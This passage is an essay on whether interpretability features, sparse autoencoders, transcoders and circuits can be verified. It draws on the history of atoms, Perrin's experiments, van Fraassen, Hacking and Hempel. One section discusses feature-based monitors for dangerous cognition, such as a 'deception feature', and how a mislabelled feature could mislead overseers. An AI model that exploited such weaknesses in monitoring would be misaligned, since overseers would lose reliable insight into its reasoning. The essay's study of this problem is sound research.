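# Can the features and circuits that interpretability finds in AI models be verified, or only inferred?

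## What are features and replacement models, and what would it mean to verify one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, by studying the numbers and operations inside it. Researchers seldom explain those numbers one by one. Instead, they propose larger units called features, join them into circuits, and sometimes use them to build a simplified substitute for part of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but don't write the procedures the network learns from it. Researchers therefore have to work backwards from the finished network to find those procedures, and then ask whether the units in their explanation are really part of the network.

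### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network takes a list of numbers that represents the input and applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions to produce numbers that represent the output. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate numbers, or lists of numbers, that the network computes, and they depend on the input. A neuron is a single unit built into the network, and its activation is one number.

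Language models of the usual kind, called transformers, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, through several parallel units called heads. The MLP sublayer (for "multi-layer perceptron") contains the neurons that matter most here, and treats each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps in this form:

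x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both sublayers add to the running list x and never overwrite it, so at any depth x equals its starting value plus everything the sublayers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Neurons are the natural place to look for meaning in a network. Some have one clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and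 HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations.

Olah and colleagues proposed looking at directions instead. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, for example 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features, understood as directions, are the fundamental units of neural networks; that the weights between features form circuits which people can study and understand; and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

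### Why there might be more features than neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out at length. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5. These false signals are called interference. The common ReLU function removes them by turning negative numbers into zero. But if two features are active together, both at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at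 a time. A space with thousands of dimensions can fit a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much milder than in the plane.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons mix features together, so the features have to be recovered some other way. The hypothesis does not settle what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to give a satisfactory definition, and mainly used one in which a feature is something that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large model. This defines a network's features by reference to another network that usually nobody has built. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed as open questions what features are and whether superposition actually occurs in networks or is merely a useful way to think about them.

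### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding candidate features. It is itself a small network, which researchers train on recorded activations from the model under study. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, it does the following with an activation h:

z = f(h)

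ĥ = b + Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The encoder f turns h into a code z, which has one number per feature and is mostly zeros. The dictionary D holds one direction for each feature. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its number in z, plus an offset b that is the same for every input. Training adjusts f, D and b to make the loss small. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Ω(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, often as the sum of the numbers in z, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses.

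Suppose an activation is h = (4, 4), the offset is b = (1, 0), and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The features must add up to h − b = (3, 4). The code z = (3, 4, 0) does this exactly with two active features, and z = (0, 0, 5) does it exactly with one. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second. The loss is therefore lower for the single-feature code, though nothing in the activation gives a reason to prefer it. The loss falls slightly further if the 5 shrinks to 4.95, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this shrinkage is a known side effect of such penalties, and that several newer designs try to avoid it. If the activation were (4, 4.2) instead, the code (0, 0, 5) would miss the second number by 0.2, which would add 0.04 to the loss. Real dictionaries nearly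 always leave some error of this sort.

In practice the numbers are far larger. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and used them to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size and λ.

### From transcoders to replacement models

An SAE rebuilds a state of the network: the same activation goes in and, approximately, comes out. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input x of an MLP sublayer and predicts what the sublayer will output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by

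z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to make ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty small. The columns of W_dec play the part of the dictionary. The equations look almost the same as those of an SAE, and the only difference is the target, but the target matters a good deal. A good SAE gives a new description of what is present at one point. A good transcoder offers a candidate for how the network gets from one point to the next.

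*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the predicted output at layer 10 is a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs at every layer gives a replacement model. The attention sublayers run as before, so even this model replaces only part of the network.

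Because errors build up from layer to layer, Ameisen and colleagues also construct a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. At every point, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at the values recorded in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly, so the match does not show that the two models produce them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which they do mechanistic faithfulness.

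From the local replacement model, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the correction terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. For example, a feature active at 2.0 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.0. Freezing attention and scaling makes the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input, but it also means the graph leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. A raw graph may have millions of arrows, so researchers prune it with an algorithm and then group similar features by hand. They have some freedom to choose a grouping that suits the claim they are making.

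A circuit is a set of connected components or features that supposedly carries out a particular task. It is a larger claim than an attribution graph, because a task covers many prompts and a graph covers only one. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later feature on one input. We cannot tell from that input alone whether an English surname would have worked as well, or whether the Polish surname would have the same effect on other inputs.

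### Two ways in which features replace something

Researchers build a replacement model by replacing a model's MLP outputs with sums of features, and they can then run the altered model.

People also use feature names in place of an account of what a model was doing. One use Bricken and colleagues hoped for from a good set of features was monitoring a network for the activation of a particular one, and Sharkey and colleagues list watching AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. Suppose such a monitor reports that "the deception feature was active". The monitor computed only that, say, entry 2,117 of z had the value 5.2 at a certain token. A person or a model chose the name "deception" after looking at examples, and the word "the" implies that there is only one such feature. A listener will probably also infer that the model was deceiving somebody.

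Verification in one sense doesn't guarantee verification in the other. A replacement model might work well even if all its features are misnamed, and a name might accurately describe a feature that plays no part in any working replacement. An engineer who swaps components faces the first risk. A regulator who reads the monitor's report faces the second, and usually has far fewer ways to check for it.

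### What remains unobserved when every number is open to inspection

Anyone with a model's files can read every weight exactly and record every activation on any input they run. Given a dictionary of features, they can also calculate each feature's activation, so the difficulty of verification does not come from missing measurements.

Nothing in the record marks the direction (0.6, 0.8) as a unit of the network's own working and (0.8, 0.6) as an arbitrary mixture. Researchers can make artificial data from features they chose and check whether a tool recovers them, but for an ordinary language model, Lamsiyah and colleagues write, there is no direct access to an agreed list of the true features. A recording of one run also does not show what the network would have done without a given feature. Researchers can alter the activation and run the network again, but this shows only how an altered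 network behaves, and no one can try every input. Sharkey and colleagues add that dictionaries describe the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, not the weights and non-linear functions that make it up. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no side, though they lean towards the view that features have some existence beyond the individual model.

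### Five separate claims

The sentence about the deception feature, and the replacement model it might come from, rest on five claims:

1. The features fit the numbers. The sums of features come close to the activations, or layer outputs, that the network really produces.
2. The label is right. The feature is active when deception is at issue, and not whenever a text contains the word "lie" or tells a story about a swindler.
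3. The feature belongs to the network and not to the tool. It is no by-product of the dictionary's size, the penalty or the random starting point of training.
4. The network uses it. Later layers respond to this direction in the ordinary course of computation, and the output depends on it.
5. The replacement computes in the same way. The chain of steps from feature to feature matches the steps in the original.

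Training an SAE or transcoder gives direct evidence only for the first claim, because the loss measures only error and sparsity. The other claims can be false even when the first is true. In the small example above, two codes fit perfectly, but at most one of them can match how the network divides up that activation. Claims in the middle of the list can also fail. A feature may be correctly labeled as information about deception even though no later layer uses it, or later layers may depend heavily on a direction that someone has mislabeled.

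Lamsiyah and colleagues make similar distinctions in their survey. They separate the recovery of a known structure, the meaning of a feature, faithfulness to the model's computation, and usefulness for some task. Usefulness is not among the five claims because, as they explain, a feature can work well in a classifier built on top of a model even if the model doesn't use it. Such a feature is still valuable, but its success in the classifier is little evidence of what the model does.

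### Verification, inference and proof

Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The descriptions are hypotheses until they are tested, but Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often presented them as conclusions. It is not obvious what should count as passing the third step.

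To verify a claim here means to check it in a way that is independent of how someone reached it and that would probably have failed if the claim were false. A low loss on the training data is poor evidence that the features are real, because training selected whatever features made the loss low. Similarly, if someone labels a feature using the twenty texts that activate it most, rereading those texts adds no evidence for the label. Bricken and colleagues observe that their SAE training did not use a feature's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a test.

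The second condition concerns how easily a false claim could pass. Suppose a true label passes a test 95 times in 100 and a false one passes 5 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that the label is true by 19. If false labels pass 80 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured how often false labels pass.

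Inference is weaker and more common than verification. A person infers that a feature represents deception when that would explain the evidence better than the alternatives considered so far. The conclusion may be reasonable, and may be true, but other explanations also fit the evidence, and nobody has yet run a test that could rule them out. The difference between inference and verification is one of degree, and an inferred claim can become a verified one as tests accumulate.

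Proof is the strictest form of verification. It derives a statement from the model's weights by valid steps and covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody will ever run. Unlike a claim verified in other ways, a proved claim cannot turn out to be false unless the proof contains a mistake. But proof requires a statement exact enough to derive, such as "on all inputs of this form, the output stays within this bound." "This feature represents deception" is not exact enough until somebody defines deception in terms of inputs and numbers, and that definition is open to dispute.

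## How has science established entities that nobody could observe?

Chemists used the idea of atoms for a century before anyone could say with confidence how much one weighed. In 1808 John Dalton proposed that each chemical element consists of identical atoms, which explained why elements combine in whole-number proportions. Some leading scientists still doubted in 1900 that atoms existed, but most of them had changed their minds by about 1910, although nobody had yet seen one. Philosophers have argued ever since about what the evidence from that decade showed, and about when people are justified in believing in something they can only infer.

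### Where observation stops

Philosophers call atoms and electrons theoretical entities because a theory posits them to explain observations and nobody observes them. Carnap (1966) called laws about such entities "theoretical laws." He held that molecules and atoms are not observable even in the broad sense in which physicists use the word.

In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued that the line between what can and cannot be observed has nothing to do with what exists. He imagined a scientist named Jones, who lives before the microscope and proposes that invisible bugs called "crobes" carry disease. Jones's disinfectants cut the death rate by 40 per cent in ten years, but philosophers still insist that crobes are a convenient fiction, since his own theory makes them too small to see. The microscope is then invented, and people can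 see the crobes.

Maxwell argued that there is no clear point at which observation turns into inference. The steps are small from looking through empty space to looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. Molecules form a similar series, from hydrogen through proteins and viruses to a diamond, which is a single molecule that anyone can hold. It would be odd to say that things exist less as they become harder to see. Maxwell also denied that anything is permanently unobservable. For example, people might be able to observe electrons if somebody discovered particles that interact very gently with them, and a drug that let people sense those particles.

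Bas van Fraassen replied in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a vague word can still mark a real difference. "Bald" is vague, but some heads are certainly bald. He counted the moons of Jupiter as observable because a traveller there could see them without a telescope. Nobody could get close enough to an electron to see it, and what we see in a cloud chamber is a trail of droplets. Van Fraassen agreed with Maxwell that observability does not decide what exists, but he thought it decides how much a person must believe to accept a theory.

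Van Fraassen called his position constructive empiricism. As the chapter *Constructive Empiricism* explains, its followers read a theory's central statements literally but need to believe only that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that whatever it implies about observable things is true. Van Fraassen (2008) points out in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that an empirically adequate theory contradicts no phenomenon anywhere in the universe or its history, so even this belief goes far beyond any evidence we could collect. A scientific realist, who thinks we can have good reason to believe in unobservable things, will ask why, if we may go beyond the evidence for observable things, we may not do so for unobservable ones. Van Fraassen answers that the dispute is about what science aims at, and that science can succeed without belief in unobservable things. This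 answer defends staying agnostic about atoms, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know how strong the evidence for them is.

### Inference to the best explanation

Realists usually defend belief in unobservable things by an argument of this form:

1. Tiny grains in still water never stop moving.
2. If water consisted of moving molecules, the grains would move in this way.
3. No other available explanation accounts for the movement as well.
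4. Therefore, water probably consists of moving molecules.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, and the best-known objections concern the step from "best available" to "probably true".

The underdetermination objection is that the same evidence always fits more than one theory. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's absolute space. One theory could say that the solar system as a whole is at rest in absolute space, and another that it moves through it at a constant velocity. Newton's laws give the same relative motions in both cases, so no observation could decide between them. Realists reply that such clear examples are rare, and that most rivals of this kind are copies of the original theory that change only a part that doesn't affect its predictions.

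Kyle Stanford's version, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), requires only that a rival theory fit the evidence collected so far, not every possible observation, and that nobody has thought of it. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly missed such rivals. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by particles that travel from all parts of a parent's body to its reproductive organs. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. If capable scientists regularly overlooked good alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some too, and premise 3 provides less support than it seems to.

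An overlooked rival is a serious threat to a hypothesis that was accepted only because its known rivals failed. The threat is smaller if the evidence would have been very surprising unless the hypothesis were at least roughly true. Stanford thinks the problem still applies to atoms, because nobody can calculate how surprising the evidence would be under a theory that nobody has thought of.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

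The French physicist Jean Perrin found evidence for molecules in Brownian movement. A heavy object dropped into a glass of water sinks and stays at the bottom, but *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) describes how a microscopic grain keeps moving irregularly and never comes to rest.

Perrin wanted to use this movement to measure Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Perrin (1926) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that the measurement mattered because chemistry gives only the ratios between the weights of atoms. If every atom became a thousand times smaller, the laws and formulas of chemistry would stay the same, so chemistry's success could not show that atoms had any definite size. Physicists had estimated N from the viscosity of gases, but their estimates ranged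 from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and relied on simplifications, such as treating molecules as spheres.

Perrin's own first method started from the atmosphere. Air gets thinner with height, and in oxygen at 0 °C the density halves every 5 kilometres. The heavier the molecule, the shorter the climb. Hydrogen molecules weigh a sixteenth as much as oxygen molecules, so in hydrogen the climb is 80 kilometres. Perrin supposed that visible grains suspended in a liquid would form a miniature atmosphere under the same rule:

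n(h) = n(0) · e^(−Nwh/RT)

Here n(h) is the concentration of grains at height h, w is the weight of one grain after subtracting the liquid's buoyancy, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. In Perrin's most careful experiment, the concentration halved every 6 thousandths of a millimetre. The concentration of oxygen halves every five kilometres, which is roughly 800 million times as far, so each grain had to weigh roughly 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin could calculate the weight of a grain from its size and density, which gave him the weight of an oxygen molecule and hence N.

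The method needs grains of equal size. Perrin worked on a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin, every day for several months to get a few tenths of a gram of such grains. He and his collaborators then varied the mass of the grains by a factor of fifty and changed their material, the liquid, and the temperature, which ranged from −9 °C to 60 °C. Avogadro's number, N, stayed the same within the margin of error, and his best value was 6.8 × 10²³.

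The second method measured how far the grains travel. In 1905 Albert Einstein had derived a formula for the displacement x of a grain along a horizontal line in a time t:

average of x² = (RT/N) · t/(3πaζ)

In the formula, a is the grain's radius and ζ is the liquid's viscosity. N is the only quantity that nobody could measure directly. The formula predicts that a grain should typically get twice as far in four times the time. In a passage quoted in *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number*, Einstein wrote that if the predicted movement did not occur, this would count heavily against the molecular theory of heat.

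At first the formula seemed to fail. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed rubber grains and found that they moved almost three times as far as the formula allowed. A trace of acid also slowed them about ninefold, which Einstein's theory could not explain. Perrin recalled that French physicists who followed the subject concluded that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. But Henri had only estimated the size of his grains. Perrin's student Chaudesaigues repeated the measurements with grains of known size and obtained about 7 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number, close to the result of the first method. Perrin attributed Henri's figures to an unknown complication or a systematic error but did not find out which. According to *A Visual History of Perrin's Brownian Motion Curves* (2021), Einstein wrote to Perrin in November 1909 that he had thought such precise measurements impossible.

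By 1926 Perrin could list many more routes, several of which had nothing to do with grains in a liquid:

| Route | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.8 |
| Distance travelled by grains | 6.4 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 6.5 |
| Scattering of light by fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on microscopic particles | 6.1 |
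| Radioactivity | 6.2 to 7.0 |

A rough calculation shows why this agreement impressed people. Suppose there were no molecules, and each route could have given any value within a thousandfold range, with each doubling equally likely. The chance of a given route landing in a band as narrow as 6.0 to 7.5 would be about one in thirty, and the chance of all four landing there would be about one in a million. Wilhelm Ostwald and Henri Poincaré, who had both withheld belief in atoms in 1900, came to accept them. Perrin considered their reality as certain as the principles of thermodynamics.

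The calculation assumes that the routes are independent and that nobody selected the results, and neither assumption holds completely. All the methods using grains assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. Perrin noted that the theory behind the hot-body figure was related to the theory of gases. In his 1909 memoir he also calculated N from the speed of ions in water, and got 3 × 10²³ with potassium and 2.5 × 10²³ with caesium. He suggested reasons why the method might break down for these ions, and his summary table gave only a range of 6 × 10²³ to 15 × 10²³ for the method, which excludes both results.

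The agreement in 1909 was also closer than the accuracy of the measurements justified. His two main methods gave 7.05 and 7.15, and two calculations based on radium gave 7.05 and 7.1. The modern value is 6.02, so all four were at least 17 per cent too high. Another collaborator, René Costantin, later found that a nearby wall slows the grains, and measurements made away from the walls lowered the displacement value to 6.4. This correction did little to weaken the evidence for countable particles, because an error of that size is tiny compared with the range of values that had seemed possible.

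### Van Fraassen's reading of the episode

Van Fraassen thinks philosophers have misunderstood what Perrin achieved. In his view, critics of atomic theory complained that it contained quantities that no measurement could determine, or for which different measurements gave conflicting values. Invisibility was not their main objection, since the rival theory, energetics, also included invisible forms of energy.

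He supports this with the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, who said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. Dumas had set out to improve atomic theory, and gave up when his measurements of mercury and sulphur vapour led to inconsistent atomic weights, though historians and philosophers often quote him as an opponent of unobservable entities. A similar problem arose with heat. For a gas of hard spheres, the theory predicts a ratio of about 1.67 between two measures of heat capacity, but experiments gave 1.4. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this overturned the whole hypothesis.

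Van Fraassen therefore describes Perrin's work as empirical grounding. A theory is empirically grounded if measurements can determine each of its important quantities and different measurements give the same value for each. Scientists normally have to use the theory itself to calculate the value from the measurement. To keep this from being circular, the philosopher Clark Glymour added the condition that the same measurements could have had results that no value would fit. Suppose a theory states that pressure times volume equals a constant R times temperature. A pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 give R = 0.2. A second measurement, with pressure 3, volume 1 and temperature 15, also gives 0.2. If the second temperature had been 11, R would have been 0.27, and the disagreement would have counted against the theory even though we used the theory to calculate both values.

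On this account, Perrin assumed that matter consists of particles and filled in the theory's missing numbers. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin modeled molecules as hard, elastic spheres, although other physicists already had reason to reject that model. Treating his results as proof that the theory was true would therefore mean accepting a false description of molecules.

The different methods of calculating Avogadro's number, N, agreed on its value but not on the shape of molecules. Their agreement supports the claim that matter comes in countable units, but is little evidence of what those units are like. This limit counts against careless realism more than against realism itself. Perrin also showed how to do without the units. If two formulas give N, we can set them equal and get a law that mentions only things we can measure, such as one connecting the decay of radium with the movement of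 resin grains. An empiricist can accept that law and stop there, but then has no explanation for why radium and resin should be connected, which realists consider a serious loss and van Fraassen does not.

### Spraying electrons

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers on both sides paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists who were looking for charges smaller than an electron's on a ball of the metal niobium. A friend told him that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that such particles are real if physicists can spray them.

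The physicists were using electrons as a tool to look for fractional charges. Other laboratories never confirmed the charges they reported, but physicists continued to build devices that depend on what electrons do. Hacking thinks that something that doesn't exist cannot have reliable effects. By this reasoning, we can know that electrons exist and have certain causal powers without having a complete theory of them. In *Reinventing Certainty*, Gross describes Hacking as a realist about only some unobservable entities.

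How Hacking's argument is supposed to work is unclear. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, offers five readings. On one, it would be a miracle for the spraying to succeed if there were no electrons. That is an inference to the best explanation, so the objections to such inferences apply. Another follows the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people truly know what they have made.

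In the eighteenth century many chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance that escapes from things when they burn. In 1783 Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in a gas that he took to be phlogiston. The gas disappeared and metallic lead formed, which is what he expected to see if the oxide absorbed phlogiston. By Hacking's standard he had a good claim to be manipulating phlogiston. But the gas was hydrogen, and it was removing oxygen from the lead oxide. Priestley did control something real, but he was wrong about what it was and what it did. Manipulation is therefore better evidence that something exists than that we have described it correctly. Hacking's standard also seems too strict, because it excludes distant stars, which nobody can manipulate.

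In *Microscopes*, a chapter of the same book, Hacking gives a different argument. Biologists mount specimens on tiny metal grids. To make one, a technician draws a large grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal along the lines. Under a microscope, the tiny grid shows the same squares and letters. Hacking thinks it absurd to doubt that the grid really has the pattern we see, since we made it that way and several kinds of microscope show the same thing. If microscopes show the grid accurately, we have reason to trust what they show of the specimen on it.

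Van Fraassen objected that the argument assumes the shrinking worked, which is what it needs to prove. A partial answer may be that a technician can shrink the grid in stages and check the early ones by eye. Someone who doubts the last stage must then suppose that the process goes wrong just when the grid becomes too small to see. The grid is still a poor guide to specimens that differ a lot from it, because a microscope might show metal lines faithfully and distort a living cell.

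Hacking put more weight on cases where unrelated instruments agree. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes depend on different physics, but both show small dense bodies in blood platelets. It would be a bizarre coincidence if both processes produced the same false image. Van Fraassen replied that people who build microscopes keep the features that persist from one image to another and discard the rest as artefacts, so some agreement is to be expected. His reply has much more force where people tuned one instrument until it matched another than where they finished both before comparing them.

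### Caloric and N-rays

Besides fitting one of Priestley's experiments, phlogiston explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can hold no more phlogiston) and why charcoal turns metal ores into metal (charcoal is full of it). But metals gain weight when they burn, although phlogiston was supposed to leave them. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier attributed the gain to oxygen from the air, and most chemists eventually agreed with him.

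Caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, was more successful still. It explained why heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and why materials expand when they are warm. Pierre-Simon Laplace also used it to correct Newton's calculated speed of sound, which was too low, by assuming that compressed air releases caloric and warms up. But in 1798 Count Rumford reported that friction from boring a cannon seemed to produce heat without limit, which no stored fluid could do.

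In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like these to argue that a theory's success is poor evidence that the things it posits exist. Realists often answer that the successful parts of the old theories survived. Laplace's calculation needs air to warm up under compression, which it does, and it works equally well if heat is not a fluid. This answer seems right, but in Laplace's time it would have been hard to tell which assumption the calculation's success depended on.

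N-rays never explained much. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced this new kind of radiation, which he said made a small spark slightly brighter. Dozens of other researchers reported seeing its effects, but several well-known physicists could not reproduce them. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the spectrum in the same places. In another demonstration, a steel file was supposed to give off N-rays that helped an observer see a dimly lit clock. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, which was not supposed to emit any, and the observer noticed no difference.

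### What kinds of evidence did the work

Many people had confirmed N-rays, but their agreement was very weak evidence because they all judged faint changes of brightness by eye and knew what they were supposed to see. Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods would go wrong in different ways. Measurements of the brightness of the sky and the decay of radium meet this condition much better than two observers watching the same spark.

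A correct prediction is stronger evidence when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Einstein's theory also had a formula for how fast grains rotate, and before Perrin tested it, nobody knew even the rough size of the effect. For grains 13 thousandths of a millimetre across, the formula gave about 14 degrees per minute. Perrin tracked small flaws inside the grains and measured 14.5. He could hardly have adjusted the theory to fit. Still, Laplace's success with caloric shows that even a good result can support a wrong assumption.

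Calibration means testing a method on something already known. Perrin's calculations used Stokes's law, which gives the speed at which a sphere falls through a liquid, and critics doubted that it held for such small grains. According to *Brownian Motion*, an editorial note in the edition of Einstein's papers, Perrin responded by checking the law against a second measurement of grain size, which he got from the length of the rows that grains form as they dry. Hacking's grid provides a similar test for microscopes.

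Manipulation helps separate a cause from something that only accompanies it, but people can successfully manipulate a thing they have misidentified, as Priestley did. Manipulation is most informative when the experimenter also tries changes that should destroy the effect. Removing the prism, for example, should have eliminated the N-ray spectrum. Blondlot could have run this test himself at any time by having someone else handle the prism without telling the observer whether it was there.

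## Are features unobservable in the way that electrons were?

Features are not hidden in the way that electrons were. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that researchers can see what a network does and explain it by unseen entities, which the researchers have to posit and then discover. This is a fair account of how people come to believe in features.

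Perrin posited molecules to explain why resin grains moved in a liquid. Even an exact record of every grain's position at every moment would not have included the molecules. A feature's activation, however, is calculated from numbers that anyone with the model's files can read, so someone who introduces a feature redescribes those numbers without positing anything else.

### Advantages that physicists did not have

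Interpretability researchers can read and change any number at any point in a model's run, and can repeat the run exactly, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a researcher to a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will.

These advantages help less than one might expect. Exact repetition removes measurement error, but a second identical run provides no new evidence. Perrin learned from repeating his experiments because he changed the grains, the liquid and the method. The freedom to change any number also makes Hacking's test too easy to pass. The physicists who sprayed electrons could have failed, but anyone can add any direction to a network's activation, even one chosen at random, and the output will often change. Being able to manipulate a direction is therefore no evidence that it is a unit of the network, though the particular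 effect of manipulating it could be.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Perrin started from a theory too, but nothing in his procedure guaranteed that his different methods would agree on Avogadro's number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are sparse and combine by addition. Some designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. An SAE produces a dictionary of features whatever activations researchers train it on, even if the network breaks these assumptions.

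Physicists could also tell from their measurements what to count as one electron, because the electric charge on tiny droplets came in whole-number multiples of a single amount. Activations, however, vary continuously, and many different dictionaries can reproduce them about equally well, so activations alone don't determine what to count as one feature.

No one in 1900 could explain the movement of Perrin's grains without molecules, but we can account for a network's output without features, because its weights and input already determine it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a full trace of the calculation amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. The trace leaves nothing out, though they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

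### What a redescription adds

If the low-level account is complete, it is natural to ask why anyone needs features. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem for science in general. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, asked why scientists who want to connect observations with one another should mention hypothetical entities at all. The dilemma, which Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes, runs as follows:

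1. The terms of a theory either serve their purpose or they do not.
2. If they do, they connect some observations with others. A law could then connect those observations directly, and the terms are unnecessary.
3. If they do not, they are certainly unnecessary.
4. Therefore, the terms of any theory are unnecessary.

In physics, the direct law in the second premise was usually one that might exist in principle. Researchers already have such a law for a neural network, because they can calculate its output for any text without mentioning features. The dilemma is therefore more pressing for features than it was for electrons.

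One of Hempel's examples suggests part of an answer. The statement "wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule uses specific gravity, which is an object's weight divided by its volume. A solid object floats if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's, whatever they are made of. Specific gravity is just a combination of weight and volume, but that combination is what matters for floating. A feature's activation is likewise a combination of numbers that researchers already had, and a good feature might play the same role in a rule about what a model will write.

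Hempel also rejected the second premise. He suggested that theoretical terms may be indispensable for inductive reasoning, which goes beyond the evidence. Suppose researchers have tried many requests for help with a weapon, and each time a particular feature was active and the model refused. They can then predict, before running the next such request, that the model will refuse it. The weights determine the exact answer, but researchers have to do the whole calculation to get it, and the weights contain no summary of the requests that nobody has tried. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later found the standard account of theories, on which his essay relied, misleading in several respects. But his point about induction still seems to hold for networks, where the recorded data are unusually easy to separate from the terms that people introduce to describe them.

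Hempel's answer explains why the concept of a feature is useful. It doesn't show that features exist in any stronger sense than specific gravity does, because a convenient summary can also support predictions.

### Summaries and things claimed to exist

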